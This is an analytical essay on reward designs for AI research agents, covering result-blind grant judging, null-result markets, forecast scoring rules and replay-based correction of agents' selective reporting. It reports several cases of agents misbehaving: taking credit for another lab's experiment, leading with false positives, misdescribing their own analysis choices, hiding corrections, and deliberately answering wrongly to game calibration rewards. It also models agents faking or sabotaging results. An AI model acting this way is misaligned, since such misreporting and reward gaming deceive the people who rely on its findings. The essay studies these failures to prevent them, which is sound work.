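Even good judges can misread a plan before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either human experts or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work. Before the work began, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Blind reviewers of the finished projects gave the AI's ideas 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. When each idea counted once, the difference between the final scores was not statistically significant, but the AI ideas' larger drop was. The model is now old, and some of the drop reflects disappointing results, which a design reward is supposed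 to ignore. But the reviewers of the finished projects also found weaknesses that the earlier reviewers had overlooked, and a funder who paid on the plan alone would have paid for ideas with those weaknesses.

### Research City

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system that allocates computing power much as a grant agency allocates money. Research City contains about ten thousand agents. A few hundred of them, the principal investigators, belong to labs, propose projects and direct the other agents. A human "mayor" decides how much computing power the city has and which topics to invite proposals on, but does not assign work.

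The mayor issues a call with a research brief, a budget and a time horizon. Each principal investigator in the invited labs either writes a proposal or declines. A decline is a full document that argues against doing the work, and the system keeps it. In an ordinary grant competition, a researcher who thinks the question is bad doesn't apply, and the funder never learns why.

Three AI judges score every proposal independently. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether the risk is worth taking. The highest-ranked proposals receive computing credit until the call's budget runs out. Since the judges decide before any result exists, a lab loses no credit for a null result.

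The labs have filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens of them have become projects. The boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points lower out of 100 than the other two judges did. Asaria and colleagues don't yet know whether bold proposals are scarce or the judge scores too harshly.

The labs do report failures. One found that widening a language model late in training left it unusable, another reported that both of its remedies for a demographic bias had failed, and a third reported that its own numerical prediction was wrong. The city's main finding came from a lab that built a language model by enlarging a smaller trained one, and reached the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened a new call to settle it. Supporters of result-blind rewards would hope for all this, but there is no second city that rewards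 positive results, so nobody knows whether labs there would have hidden their failures.

Results can also affect the reward indirectly through reputation, which in Research City depends on the success of past projects. If the judges can see a lab's reputation, a lab with several null results may lose its next grant, which again makes a positive result worth more than a null one. In that case, Asaria and colleagues would use a lottery among proposals near the funding line. They leave open whether a well-executed study with a null result should count as a success.

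In one incident similar to the problem that the model leaves unsolved, an agent in a funded project looked through the jobs running on shared computers, claimed another lab's experiment as its own earlier work and cited the numbers. The agent may have been confused rather than dishonest, but it still took credit for work it had not done.

### Too many proposals

One small call in Research City drew nearly a hundred proposals. Human scientists submit few proposals because each takes weeks to write, but an agent can produce one with little effort. The volume burdens the judges and makes their mistakes easier to exploit. If a weak proposal has a 5% chance of getting past the judges and their errors are independent, an agent that submits 20 has the same 64% chance of at least one success as an agent that runs 20 significance tests.

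Asaria and colleagues list three possible remedies but have not chosen among them: a charge for each application, a cap on applications per lab, and a quick screening before full review. Human funders already face the same problem. The American medical research funder NIH (2025) limited each lead researcher to six applications a year after finding that AI tools had allowed some to submit more than 40 in a single round. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications to 12 funders in six countries rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who gathered the figures, think AI explains a significant part of the rise, though not necessarily all.

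A cap works only if one applicant can't pose as several. That is manageable in Research City, where every principal investigator has a stable identity, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that in an open market one party could create many agents under false identities. A charge would still work there, since each agent has to pay. But it also discourages proposals that are unlikely to be accepted, and these will often be the bold ones.

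### Paying for negative findings

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, would also let agents sell their null results. Like Bisht and colleagues, they expect agents to converge on the same ideas, and they worry that agents will repeat one another's failures unless somebody shares them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) measures how misleading the existing record is with a "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true. If a literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful and only 36% are true, the gap is 0.56. The estimated gap for cancer biology is about 0.35.

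Such a market isn't result-blind, because it pays for results after they exist, but it can offset a reward for positive findings elsewhere. In the model above, suppose a null result earns N. An agent then gains by faking a positive result when (1 − p)(R − N) + c exceeds qF. With N = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the expected penalty needed to deter faking falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and it falls to 0.1 when a null earns as much as a positive result. If a null earned more than a positive result, agents would have a reason to fake nulls.

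Null results are hard to sell because buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. For example, if a laboratory advertises that a certain molecule failed as a catalyst, it has already given away most of what it had to sell.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest getting around this with a registry where laboratories publish a hash of the settings of every experiment they run. An agent planning an experiment hashes its own settings and looks for a match. If it finds one, it knows that someone has already done the work, but not what they found. To see the data, the agent commits part of its budget through an automatic contract, and the original laboratory receives a fee.

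The registry would need a common format for describing experiments. Otherwise, two laboratories that ran the same experiment but recorded the temperature in different units would produce different hashes. A match may also reveal the result to someone who hasn't run the experiment, because an experiment that was run but never published most likely failed.

Fees also give agents a reason to produce nulls just to sell them. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to run large numbers of meaningless experiments, choosing ones that others are likely to look up, and some to register false nulls to steer rivals away from promising work. The researchers propose that sellers lock up a deposit in proportion to the fee they ask, and forfeit it if an audit finds that they farmed or falsified the data. The deposit corresponds to F in the model, so its deterrent effect depends on how good the audits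 are. Auditing a null is hard, because contamination or a drifting instrument can produce a wrong one without any dishonesty. Deposits would also favour rich institutions, which can afford to leave their money locked up for longer.

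## The case for rewarding accurate advance predictions

A result-blind reward is the same for a good plan whether or not the agent can predict the result. Some people would instead have the agent state the probability of a registered event before each experiment, and reward it according to how close that probability was to what happened. In the label-smoothing registration, the event would be that the whole confidence interval lies above zero. After a null result, a cautious agent would lose little of the reward, while an agent that had been nearly certain of success would lose almost all of it.

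*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tried most of this procedure but did not reward the forecasts. Six frontier models each read recent papers on language technology and proposed five small experiments per paper. For each experiment, the model registered one event, a named statistic passing a threshold, and gave the probability of that event before any experiment ran.

### The Brier score

The usual formula is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If s is the probability the agent stated, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is the squared error (s − x)². Lower scores are better, so the matching reward is 1 − (s − x)². An agent that said 60% earns 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. An agent that said 99% earns almost 1 if the event happens and about 0.02 if it doesn't.

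A proper scoring rule is one under which stating one's true probability earns the most on average. Suppose the agent really believes the probability is p. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on what the agent says, and the second is zero only when s = p, so the agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. An agent that believes 60% and says 90% adds 0.09 to its expected penalty. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were the plain distance between s and x, an agent that believed 60% would do best by saying 100%.

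*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, contrasts the Brier score with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certain events even if it forecasts poorly.

The score covers only the forecast, so an agent can still exaggerate in its write-up. But a reader can compare the write-up's claims with the probability the agent gave beforehand.

### Predictable experiments pay best

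Rewarding accurate predictions creates a bad incentive when the agent also picks the experiment. An agent that honestly reports a probability p expects to earn 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when p = 0.5 and about 0.99 when p = 0.99, so its best strategy is to run experiments whose outcome everyone already knows.

A different proper scoring rule wouldn't help. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) sets out the standard result that under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward is a strictly convex function of their beliefs. For a yes-or-no event, the expected reward is therefore always highest when the forecaster is certain either that the event will happen or that it won't.

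Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that rewarding accurate forecasts can encourage bad advice when an expert both recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. In their example, the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under their version of the Brier reward, the expert's expected reward is 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one. With ten possible outcomes, the expected reward is ten times as high for the bad recommendation.

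Kanke's results show that the raw score depends heavily on which events an agent registers. The events registered by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra happened 20% of the time, and those registered by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 happened 55% of the time. If each model had always given that rate as its prediction, their Brier scores would have been 0.16 and about 0.25. Their actual scores were 0.120 and 0.222, so most of the gap between them reflects the events they chose. GPT-6 Astra seems to have had good reasons for its choices, since it usually required a confidence bound, not just the estimate, to pass the threshold. But a model trained on the raw score could get the same advantage by registering thresholds that no experiment would reach.

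### Paying for improvement on a reference forecast

One repair is to pay only for doing better than a reference forecast r, which someone else makes for the same event. The reward becomes

(r − x)² − (s − x)².

In expectation, the p(1 − p) terms cancel, leaving (p − r)² − (s − p)². The agent can't change r, so honesty is still optimal, and an honest agent expects to earn (p − r)². It earns nothing if its prediction matches the reference.

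| Experiment | Agent's probability p | Reference r | Expected Brier reward | Expected reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the outcome | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Nobody can tell | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Agent knows somewhat more than the reference | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Agent thinks the reference is badly wrong | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Some prediction markets already pay this way. Under a market scoring rule, forecasters take turns revising a shared probability, and the market pays each one according to how much more accurate their forecast is than the previous one.

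The reference forecaster has to read the registration. If the reference, r, were the simplest one, the average rate at which past events happened (37% in Kanke's study), an agent could register something certain to happen and receive a reward of (1 − 0.37)², or about 0.40, for no insight. Kanke had a fresh instance of each model make forecasts from only the paper and the five registrations, and a developer could use those forecasts as r.

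Even then, an agent can raise its reward by withholding information from the reference. If it secretly runs the experiment first, it knows the answer and earns 0.25 when the reference forecast is 50%. A launch gate like the one in AFS would prevent this on the machines it controls. Vague registrations are harder to police, because an agent that knows which reading it intends can forecast better than an outsider who doesn't.

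The second row of the table shows a more basic limitation. If the agent and the reference both assign 50%, the agent earns no reward, even though the result would settle a question that neither could answer beforehand. The formula rewards the agent only for what it knew in advance, regardless of how much anyone learns from the experiment, which is one reason some people prefer to reward surprising results.

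### Forecasters who can change the outcome

A research agent usually writes the code and runs the experiment as well as predicting the result, so it can make its forecast come true. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies this problem in prediction markets. If a company runs an internal market on whether a product will launch successfully, an employee who has bet on failure gains by sabotaging the launch.

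Once the agent has stated a probability s, it earns 1 − (1 − s)² if the event happens and 1 − s² if it doesn't, so it gains 2s − 1 by turning a null result into a positive one. An agent that said 50% gains nothing from the switch, but one that said 90% gains 0.8. In the earlier model of faking, the same switch gained 1 under a reward for positive results and nothing under a result-blind reward. Forecast rewards thus bring back part of the motive for p-hacking, and this motive grows with the agent's stated confidence. An agent that had forecast failure has the opposite motive, and could leave a bug in the label-smoothing code.

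Rewarding improvement over the reference changes the difference between the rewards for success and failure to 2(s − r), so an agent that agrees with the reference has no reason to tamper. But it makes tampering more attractive to an agent that plans it from the start. Suppose the reference gives a 20% chance of success and the agent can force either outcome. Predicting failure and causing it earns 0.04, while predicting success and faking it earns 0.64. A rule meant to discourage dull experiments therefore gives the largest reward to an agent that fabricates an unexpected finding.

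Shi and colleagues characterise the proper scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for harming the principal, the person who pays for the forecasts. They also show that, with n forecasters, the principal may have to pay on the order of n times as much under such rules as under a mechanism without this protection.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a related conclusion about experts who recommend an action. They find that the only rules that never reward bad advice work like giving the expert shares in the principal's project. The expert profits when the project does well, can't profit from its failure, and has a strict incentive to reveal only how valuable the project will be on average, not the probability of any particular outcome. This suits research poorly, because if the principal wants label smoothing to work, the shares reward positive results. If she instead wants to know whether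 it works, the shares should pay according to the value of that knowledge, which someone has to quantify.

### Separate executors and outside thresholds

Supporters reply that the agent making the forecast shouldn't run the experiment. In Kanke's study, one of two other agents implemented each proposal without seeing the forecasts, the ranking or the name of the model that made it. Software then deleted the submitted results, reran the evaluation on a new machine and used the new results to determine whether the event had happened. This worked for 412 of the 415 experiments, so the arrangement is practical at least for experiments that take under 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

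The separation has some gaps. The rerun used the executor's code, so it would repeat any error in that code, and Kanke relied on three AI auditors to find such errors. In 58 cases the executor was another instance of the model that had proposed the experiment, so it might have guessed the forecast without seeing it. The executor also needs a reward that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as one for following the registration faithfully.

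A separate executor doesn't stop the agent from choosing a convenient threshold. On one paper, four of Kanke's agents (counting each team of agents as one) tested whether a language model's own prediction errors did more damage than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and their events happened, but the fourth had set it at 8 and its event didn't. Supporters would therefore have somebody else set the threshold, perhaps at the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

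*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) takes a similar precaution with agents that forecast the effects of changes to their own code. The agent may rewrite its forecasting program but not the definitions of the outcomes or the formula for the loss. For coding tasks, the possible outcomes include a run that never finishes and a run that finishes without producing any code, so an agent can't escape the penalty for a bad forecast by letting the experiment crash.

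Another problem arises if people use the forecasts to decide which experiments to run. An agent that wants its project funded then has a reason to overstate its chances, and nobody checks the forecasts for experiments that don't run. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a solution by the economists and computer scientists Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues. The principal picks an experiment at random, giving each one some chance, and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the one picked. If an experiment had a 10% chance of running, its score is multiplied by 10, so on average every forecast counts equally. This makes the scores noisy, since the score for an experiment with a 1% chance would be multiplied by 100. Kanke avoided the problem by running every experiment.

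In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes making forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses. Neither then gains by choosing a predictable experiment, because that helps both equally. This is close to the reference forecast above, except that a rival's forecast serves as the reference. It also assumes that the forecasters don't run the experiment.

### Calibration rewards in training

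Training on forecast rewards works for question answering. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the error was 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty cut the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

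The improvement partly carried over to six other sets of questions, where the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. An error of 21 percentage points is still large, and a research agent's next experiment will often be unlike anything the agent trained on.

Later work moved from questions with known answers to real events. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained models on about 52,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, and rewarding only the Brier score made the models explore less on hard questions, so they combined the two rewards. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent on live events with the Brier score as the only reward, and the agent's forecasts generally improved over eight days.

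In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let an agent search for its own evidence on 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the agent searched less. But its Brier score on new questions was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. An agent can therefore become better calibrated and still have little ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is the ability that scoring against a reference forecast would reward.

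In all of this work, the model did not choose the question and could not change an outside event. It did control whether its own answer was right, and there is some evidence of models steering that outcome. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that, under badly designed rewards, models learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose, with low confidence, so that their confidence would be accurate.

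The arithmetic explains why they did this only on some questions. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus twice the Brier score. If a model has probability p of being right and tries honestly, its expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is −0.125 at p = 0.25. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so cheating earns more on every question where p is below one half. If the Brier score is counted only once, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², so trying is always better.

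That fix doesn't transfer to experiments. In question answering, the bonus rewards correct answers, which everyone wants. The equivalent bonus for a research agent would reward it whenever the registered event happened. If that event is a positive finding, this brings back the reward for positive findings that rewards for accurate forecasts were supposed to replace. Without the bonus, an agent that runs its own experiments can earn a perfect score by predicting that an experiment will fail and then making it fail.

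A direct test is probably affordable. Afifi and colleagues' training run used about 17,000 forecasts, and Kanke's experiments cost around $3 each when a single agent proposed them, so a run of the same size with a fresh experiment for every forecast would cost roughly $50,000. The test would show whether an agent rewarded for accurate forecasts comes to favor dull experiments, and whether a reference forecast and a separate executor prevent that.

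## The case for free search with correction afterwards

Registered plans, graded designs and scored forecasts all make the agent commit to something before it sees the data. Supporters of free search think this is too restrictive, because the planned analysis often turns out to be wrong once the data are in, and an agent that notices this should change course. They would let it do so, then measure how much its choice of analysis depended on the results and adjust the statistics to account for that. This dependence is hard to measure in human scientists because their memory of the data can't be erased, but anyone with the budget can reset an agent and rerun it on slightly different datasets.

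### Why good analysis responds to the data

Honest researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) cites a study of sleep among poor workers in Chennai. The economists had registered daily net savings as an outcome, but participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, which lowered the figure regardless of how they slept. Deposits were the better measure. A plan could in principle cover every such contingency, but the plan for one 50-page economics paper ran to 159 pages, and ten more plans followed for later work on the same experiment. An AI agent could write a plan that long quickly, but it would still have to foresee problems like the withdrawals.

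Some critics doubt that a fixed plan helps even when the research goes as planned. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. Where that link is weak, preregistration controls the error rate of a test that provides little evidence about the theory, and they see no reason to expect that writing plans will produce better theories. The label-smoothing registration has this limitation, since it would establish whether accuracy rises by half a point but would not explain the rise.

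*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) disputes a common argument for preregistration, that using the same data to choose an analysis and run the test always makes the test invalid. The test can still be valid if researchers account for the choice by measuring how unusual the result is among only those datasets that would have led to the same analysis. Human researchers can rarely do this calculation, because they don't know what they would have done with different data.

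### Rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues rerun an agent to find out what it would have done. To measure how badly agents select findings, they first simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme, each with 2,000 participants and 18 outcome measures, none of which the programme affected. They asked agents to explore the data and report "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 led with a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

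Their correction has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value p and saves the code for its chosen analysis.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples, usually a tenth of the data, and run the saved code on each. They sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is p or lower, and an unfavourable group.
3. They give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run.
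4. Each copy chooses its own analysis and writes down its statistical model and null hypothesis. Only then does it see the original description and judge whether the two match.

An agent that ignores the results will choose the original analysis equally often in both groups. Let a₁ be the share of copies that choose it in the favourable group and a₀ the share in the unfavourable group. If there is no true effect, a p-value of p or lower occurs with probability p, so the agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis is p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀. The selection multiplier compares the favourable group with this overall chance:

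λ = a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

By Bayes' rule, λp is the probability of a p-value this low among the datasets on which the agent would have chosen this analysis, so λp is the corrected p-value.

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.03, and copies of it choose the same analysis on 25% of the favourable subsamples and 10% of the others. The overall chance of choosing that analysis is 0.03 × 0.25 + 0.97 × 0.10, or about 0.104, so λ is about 2.4 and the corrected p-value is 0.072, which is no longer significant. If both shares had been 10%, λ would have been 1 and the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

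In a test on real data, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna survey answers from 46 countries. Writing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, they asked for the most compelling finding on whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose support for helping the unemployed, which had a p-value of 0.0123, because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In its log, it described the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". But in replays, copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and only 32 of 500 others, which suggests that the results did influence its choice. These counts give a λ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.0299, so the finding remained statistically significant.

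Selection also varies with the task. On data from a 1994 study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants, GPT-6-Luna had a λ of 1.72 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a λ of 1.00. Sonnet did not lead with the most striking result, and its stated reason was that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. But it led with a false positive in 74% of the simulated trials, so a model's restraint on one task is poor evidence of how it will report results on another.

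### What the correction assumes

The method corrects only for the agent's choices, so if a person reads the first result and asks the agent to look again, the person's selection goes uncorrected. The method also works only if the agent reports truthfully what it did, its code does what the agent says it does, and the copies recognise a matching analysis. It therefore does not protect against fabrication or misreporting.

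The data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, which rules out most time series. The agent must also choose the same analysis reasonably often. A request to "find me something interesting" could lead it to an analysis that it almost never repeats. When no copy repeats the original analysis, the procedure counts the finding as not significant. This happened in 19 of the trials in one set of 99 simulated trials.

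The hardest assumption to check is that the agent selects at least as strongly on small subsamples as on the full data. A faint pattern may be visible in 2,000 records and influence the agent's choice, but disappear in 200. λ can then come out too low, and more replays will not fix it.

This makes replay better suited to large existing datasets than to many experiments that agents run themselves. For example, the label-smoothing experiment has 16 pairs of training runs, so a tenth of that is fewer than two pairs.

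### How well replay works, and what it costs

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method with GPT-6-Luna, the agent that selected most heavily. For the placebo tests, they took data from three published studies and either shuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody received. The replay test counts a finding as significant only if the upper confidence limit of the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

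| Data | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Real studies with a placebo treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trials, programme raises employment by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trials, programme raises employment by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction removes nearly all of the excess false positives. It also detects true effects less often than a single test of employment fixed in advance, which would have detected the smaller effect 78.8% of the time and the larger one 99.0%. But that comparison favours the fixed plan, because its author would have had to guess which of the 18 measures the programme affects. A plan that registered all 18 and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 18, would detect the smaller effect on employment only about 42% of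 the time. In 13 of the 198 trials with a true effect, the agent chose an outcome that the programme did not change, and the replay test rejected all 13 findings.

Correcting a finding afterwards requires replaying the agent many times. The simulated trials with no effect took 640 replays for each finding, the immigration analysis took 1,000 and the minimum-wage analysis 3,000. Almost all the time goes to the agent's search, which in some experiments took up to 157,000 times as long as running the code it settled on. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore sort the subsamples with the saved code first and use a small pilot to decide how many replays each group needs, which cut the number of replays by a factor of three to five. Even so, correcting a finding takes hundreds of times as much computation as producing it. That may be reasonable for a result that will influence policy, but hardly for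 every regression an agent runs.

### Why agents' own corrections fail

Having agents correct for their own searches would take much less compute, and many of them try to. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied a Holm correction, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay method raised it only to 0.053.

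But the agent counts only the tests it happened to run, and that number depends on the data. On subsamples of the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported on any dataset, and the replays produced 129 of these. Correcting for just 38 would have raised the p-value to 1. Correcting for the 26 on the agent's list was enough to eliminate the finding, but it still didn't make the test valid.

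Agents also tend to put their corrections where readers are likely to miss them. In the simulated trials with no effect, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests. But no agent returned the corrected p-value as its main one, and it appeared in the opening lines of the reports for at most a quarter of the significant findings. GPT-6-Luna's opening lines included no concrete reason for doubt in 85% of cases.

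Agents' corrections are also inconsistent. On 49 simulated trials with a true effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. Its own corrections kept 30 of the 49 findings, while a correction based on how the agent selects analyses kept 39.

### Stating the reason for an unplanned analysis

Sarfati and Vilfort offer a method that needs no replays. The researcher reports every registered result, adds an unplanned one, and states which results would have led her to add it. Sarfati and Vilfort call the datasets that would give those results the deviation set. The confidence interval for the unplanned estimate then accounts for readers seeing that estimate only when the data fall in the deviation set.

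Suppose an agent registers one analysis and adds a second only if the first is significant. If neither effect exists and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, about 18% of the second analyses the agent reports will be significant, instead of 5%.

To correct for this, let x be the registered estimate and y the unplanned one, both in standard errors, with correlation ρ. The part of x that is uncorrelated with y is r = x − ρy. Holding r fixed, the agent would have reported y only if r + ρy was above 1.96 or below −1.96, so y follows a normal distribution with the values that fail this condition cut off.

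If y = 2.2, the ordinary p-value is 0.028. When x = 2.5, r = 1.4, and the agent would in practice have reported y only if it was at least 1.12. Given that restriction, 2.2 is not very surprising, and the corrected p-value is about 0.21. When x = 4, y could have been as low as −1.88 and still been reported, so the corrected p-value is 0.029. The correction is large only when the registered result came close to missing the condition.

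Some departures from the plan need no correction. If the agent changes its analysis because of a coding error, a newly published method or the results of a separate pilot, the change does not depend on the estimates the agent later reports, so the ordinary interval is still valid.

All this depends on the stated reason being true. GPT-6-Luna's "breadth check" shows that an agent's account of its choices can be wrong. Sarfati and Vilfort suggest that journals could set a default, such as assuming that researchers report unplanned results only when they are significant at the 5% level. Replays could also test whether an agent follows its stated rule. Either way, the method only supplements a registered plan.

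### Reporting many analyses

Another option is a multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible analysis and reporting the spread of results. This is attractive because conclusions can depend on the workflow. When seventy teams analysed the same brain imaging dataset, no two used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed substantially. Running hundreds of workflows used to be laborious, but an agent can do it routinely.

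*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform on which agents carry out such analyses. One collaborator wanted to know whether schizophrenia alters the connections between brain systems more than those within them. The agent ran 480 specifications on data from 363 people to test this and two related hypotheses. For this hypothesis, the specifications reduced to 24 distinct comparisons, 12 of which supported it. Every comparison that measured connectivity with either of two standard correlations supported the hypothesis, and every comparison that used partial correlation or mutual information failed to. If a registered plan had named only one of these measures, the agent would have produced a clear answer for or against the hypothesis, and nobody would have learned that the answer depended on the measure.

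The same example shows why the overall percentage means little. If the menu had included a third measure that behaved like the two standard correlations, support would have risen from 50% to 60% without any new evidence. An agent rewarded for robust findings could fill the menu with near-copies of the analysis that works.

A single mistake can also corrupt hundreds of results. After a server fault, a general-purpose agent took over the scoring and counted all significant differences as support, even those in the wrong direction, so support for the hypothesis looked almost universal. The platform's automated review missed the error, and a person found it by reading the code and results.

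A spread of analyses also measures something different from a p-value, because a result can be typical of what analysts find and still be unlikely to arise by chance. Gunsilius and colleagues used a measure that other researchers had proposed to compare the immigration finding with 811 analyses that agents had run on the same data. About 12% of those analyses gave results at least as negative, so the finding was unremarkable by that measure, although its corrected p-value was 0.03.

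Chen and colleagues combine free search with later checks. In one project, the agent tried 116 ways of predicting cognitive ability from brain connectivity. The researcher then froze one workflow before comparing it with a published method. The frozen workflow did better in all ten repeated tests, with a median correlation of 0.33 against 0.24. But the tests used the same group of people as the search, and Chen and colleagues accept that such tests are no substitute for independent replication.

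### What defenders of preregistration reply

Defenders of preregistration say they propose a looser rule than the one critics attack. In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (2019), Nosek, Beck and colleagues allow researchers to depart from their plans as long as they say so, since the purpose is to let readers tell planned analyses from unplanned ones. Daniël Lakens argues in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (2019) that a plan lets outsiders judge how easily a test could have gone against the hypothesis. Lakens's argument partly answers Szollosi and colleagues, because even a strong theory needs a test that it could fail, although preregistration will not improve a weak one.

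They can also reply to Devezer and colleagues that correcting for a choice requires knowing how the researcher made it. Replay has to estimate this from hundreds of runs. Preregistration in effect makes λ equal to 1 without those runs, because an agent that follows a plan chooses the same analysis whatever the data show. Gunsilius and colleagues confirmed this by giving agents fixed rules. When the rule was to report one named analysis regardless of the result, every copy did so and λ was 1.00. When the rule was to report the named analysis only if it was significant in the desired direction, and otherwise the most favourable alternative, λ was 14.3 and correction raised a p-value from 0.026 to 0.37.

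Gundersen, a computer scientist, found that none of the twenty leading AI journals offered Registered Reports. In a magazine column, he looked for a good case against the format, couldn't make one, and concluded that journals should offer it. He listed some work that it doesn't suit, though, including theory, exploratory studies, new ideas that researchers need to publish quickly, and papers for conferences with a single deadline. The last two concern delay, which AI reviewers could shorten. Exploratory work is a stronger case for free search, since the agent doesn't yet have a hypothesis to register.

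How much an agent needs a correction for that search depends on how easily it can collect new data. An agent that notices a pattern in its training runs can register it and test it on fresh random seeds, which is simpler than replaying the search and also works with small samples. Replay is more useful for historical samples, such as survey answers from 1985 or data on restaurants in 1992, because nobody can go back and collect a second sample for a registered follow-up.

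## The case for rewarding results

Replays and registered follow-ups make findings more trustworthy, but they don't help an agent decide where to look for them. People who would reward results think that decision is the harder problem. They argue that society pays for research to get discoveries, and that a careful test of a hopeless idea is mostly a waste. The ideation–execution experiment showed that reviewers can't reliably identify hopeless ideas before they're tested. On this view, an agent can learn which kinds of hypothesis are worth testing only from results.

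### Two families of experiments

Suppose an agent tries to improve image classifiers and can propose two kinds of experiment. Changes to the training data work 30% of the time, and new activation functions (the formulas a network applies at each unit) work 2% of the time. Suppose also that the experiments are equally well designed and, for now, that every experiment gives the right answer.

Let x be the agent's probability of proposing a data experiment, and let r_D and r_A be the average rewards for data and activation experiments. The agent's expected reward is x·r_D + (1 − x)·r_A. Standard reinforcement learning pushes the agent toward data experiments with a force proportional to

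x(1 − x)(r_D − r_A).

A strictly result-blind reward is the same for both kinds of experiment, so r_D − r_A is zero and training never shifts the agent's proposals toward either kind. An agent that starts by splitting its proposals evenly will keep making about 16 discoveries per 100 experiments. If the reward is instead 1 for each success, the difference is 0.28, and training shifts the agent toward data experiments until it makes about 30 discoveries per 100.

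Supporters of result-blind rewards can reply that a grader may score data experiments higher for asking a more promising question. That would work, but the grader would have to know that data experiments succeed more often, and somebody must have learned that from results.

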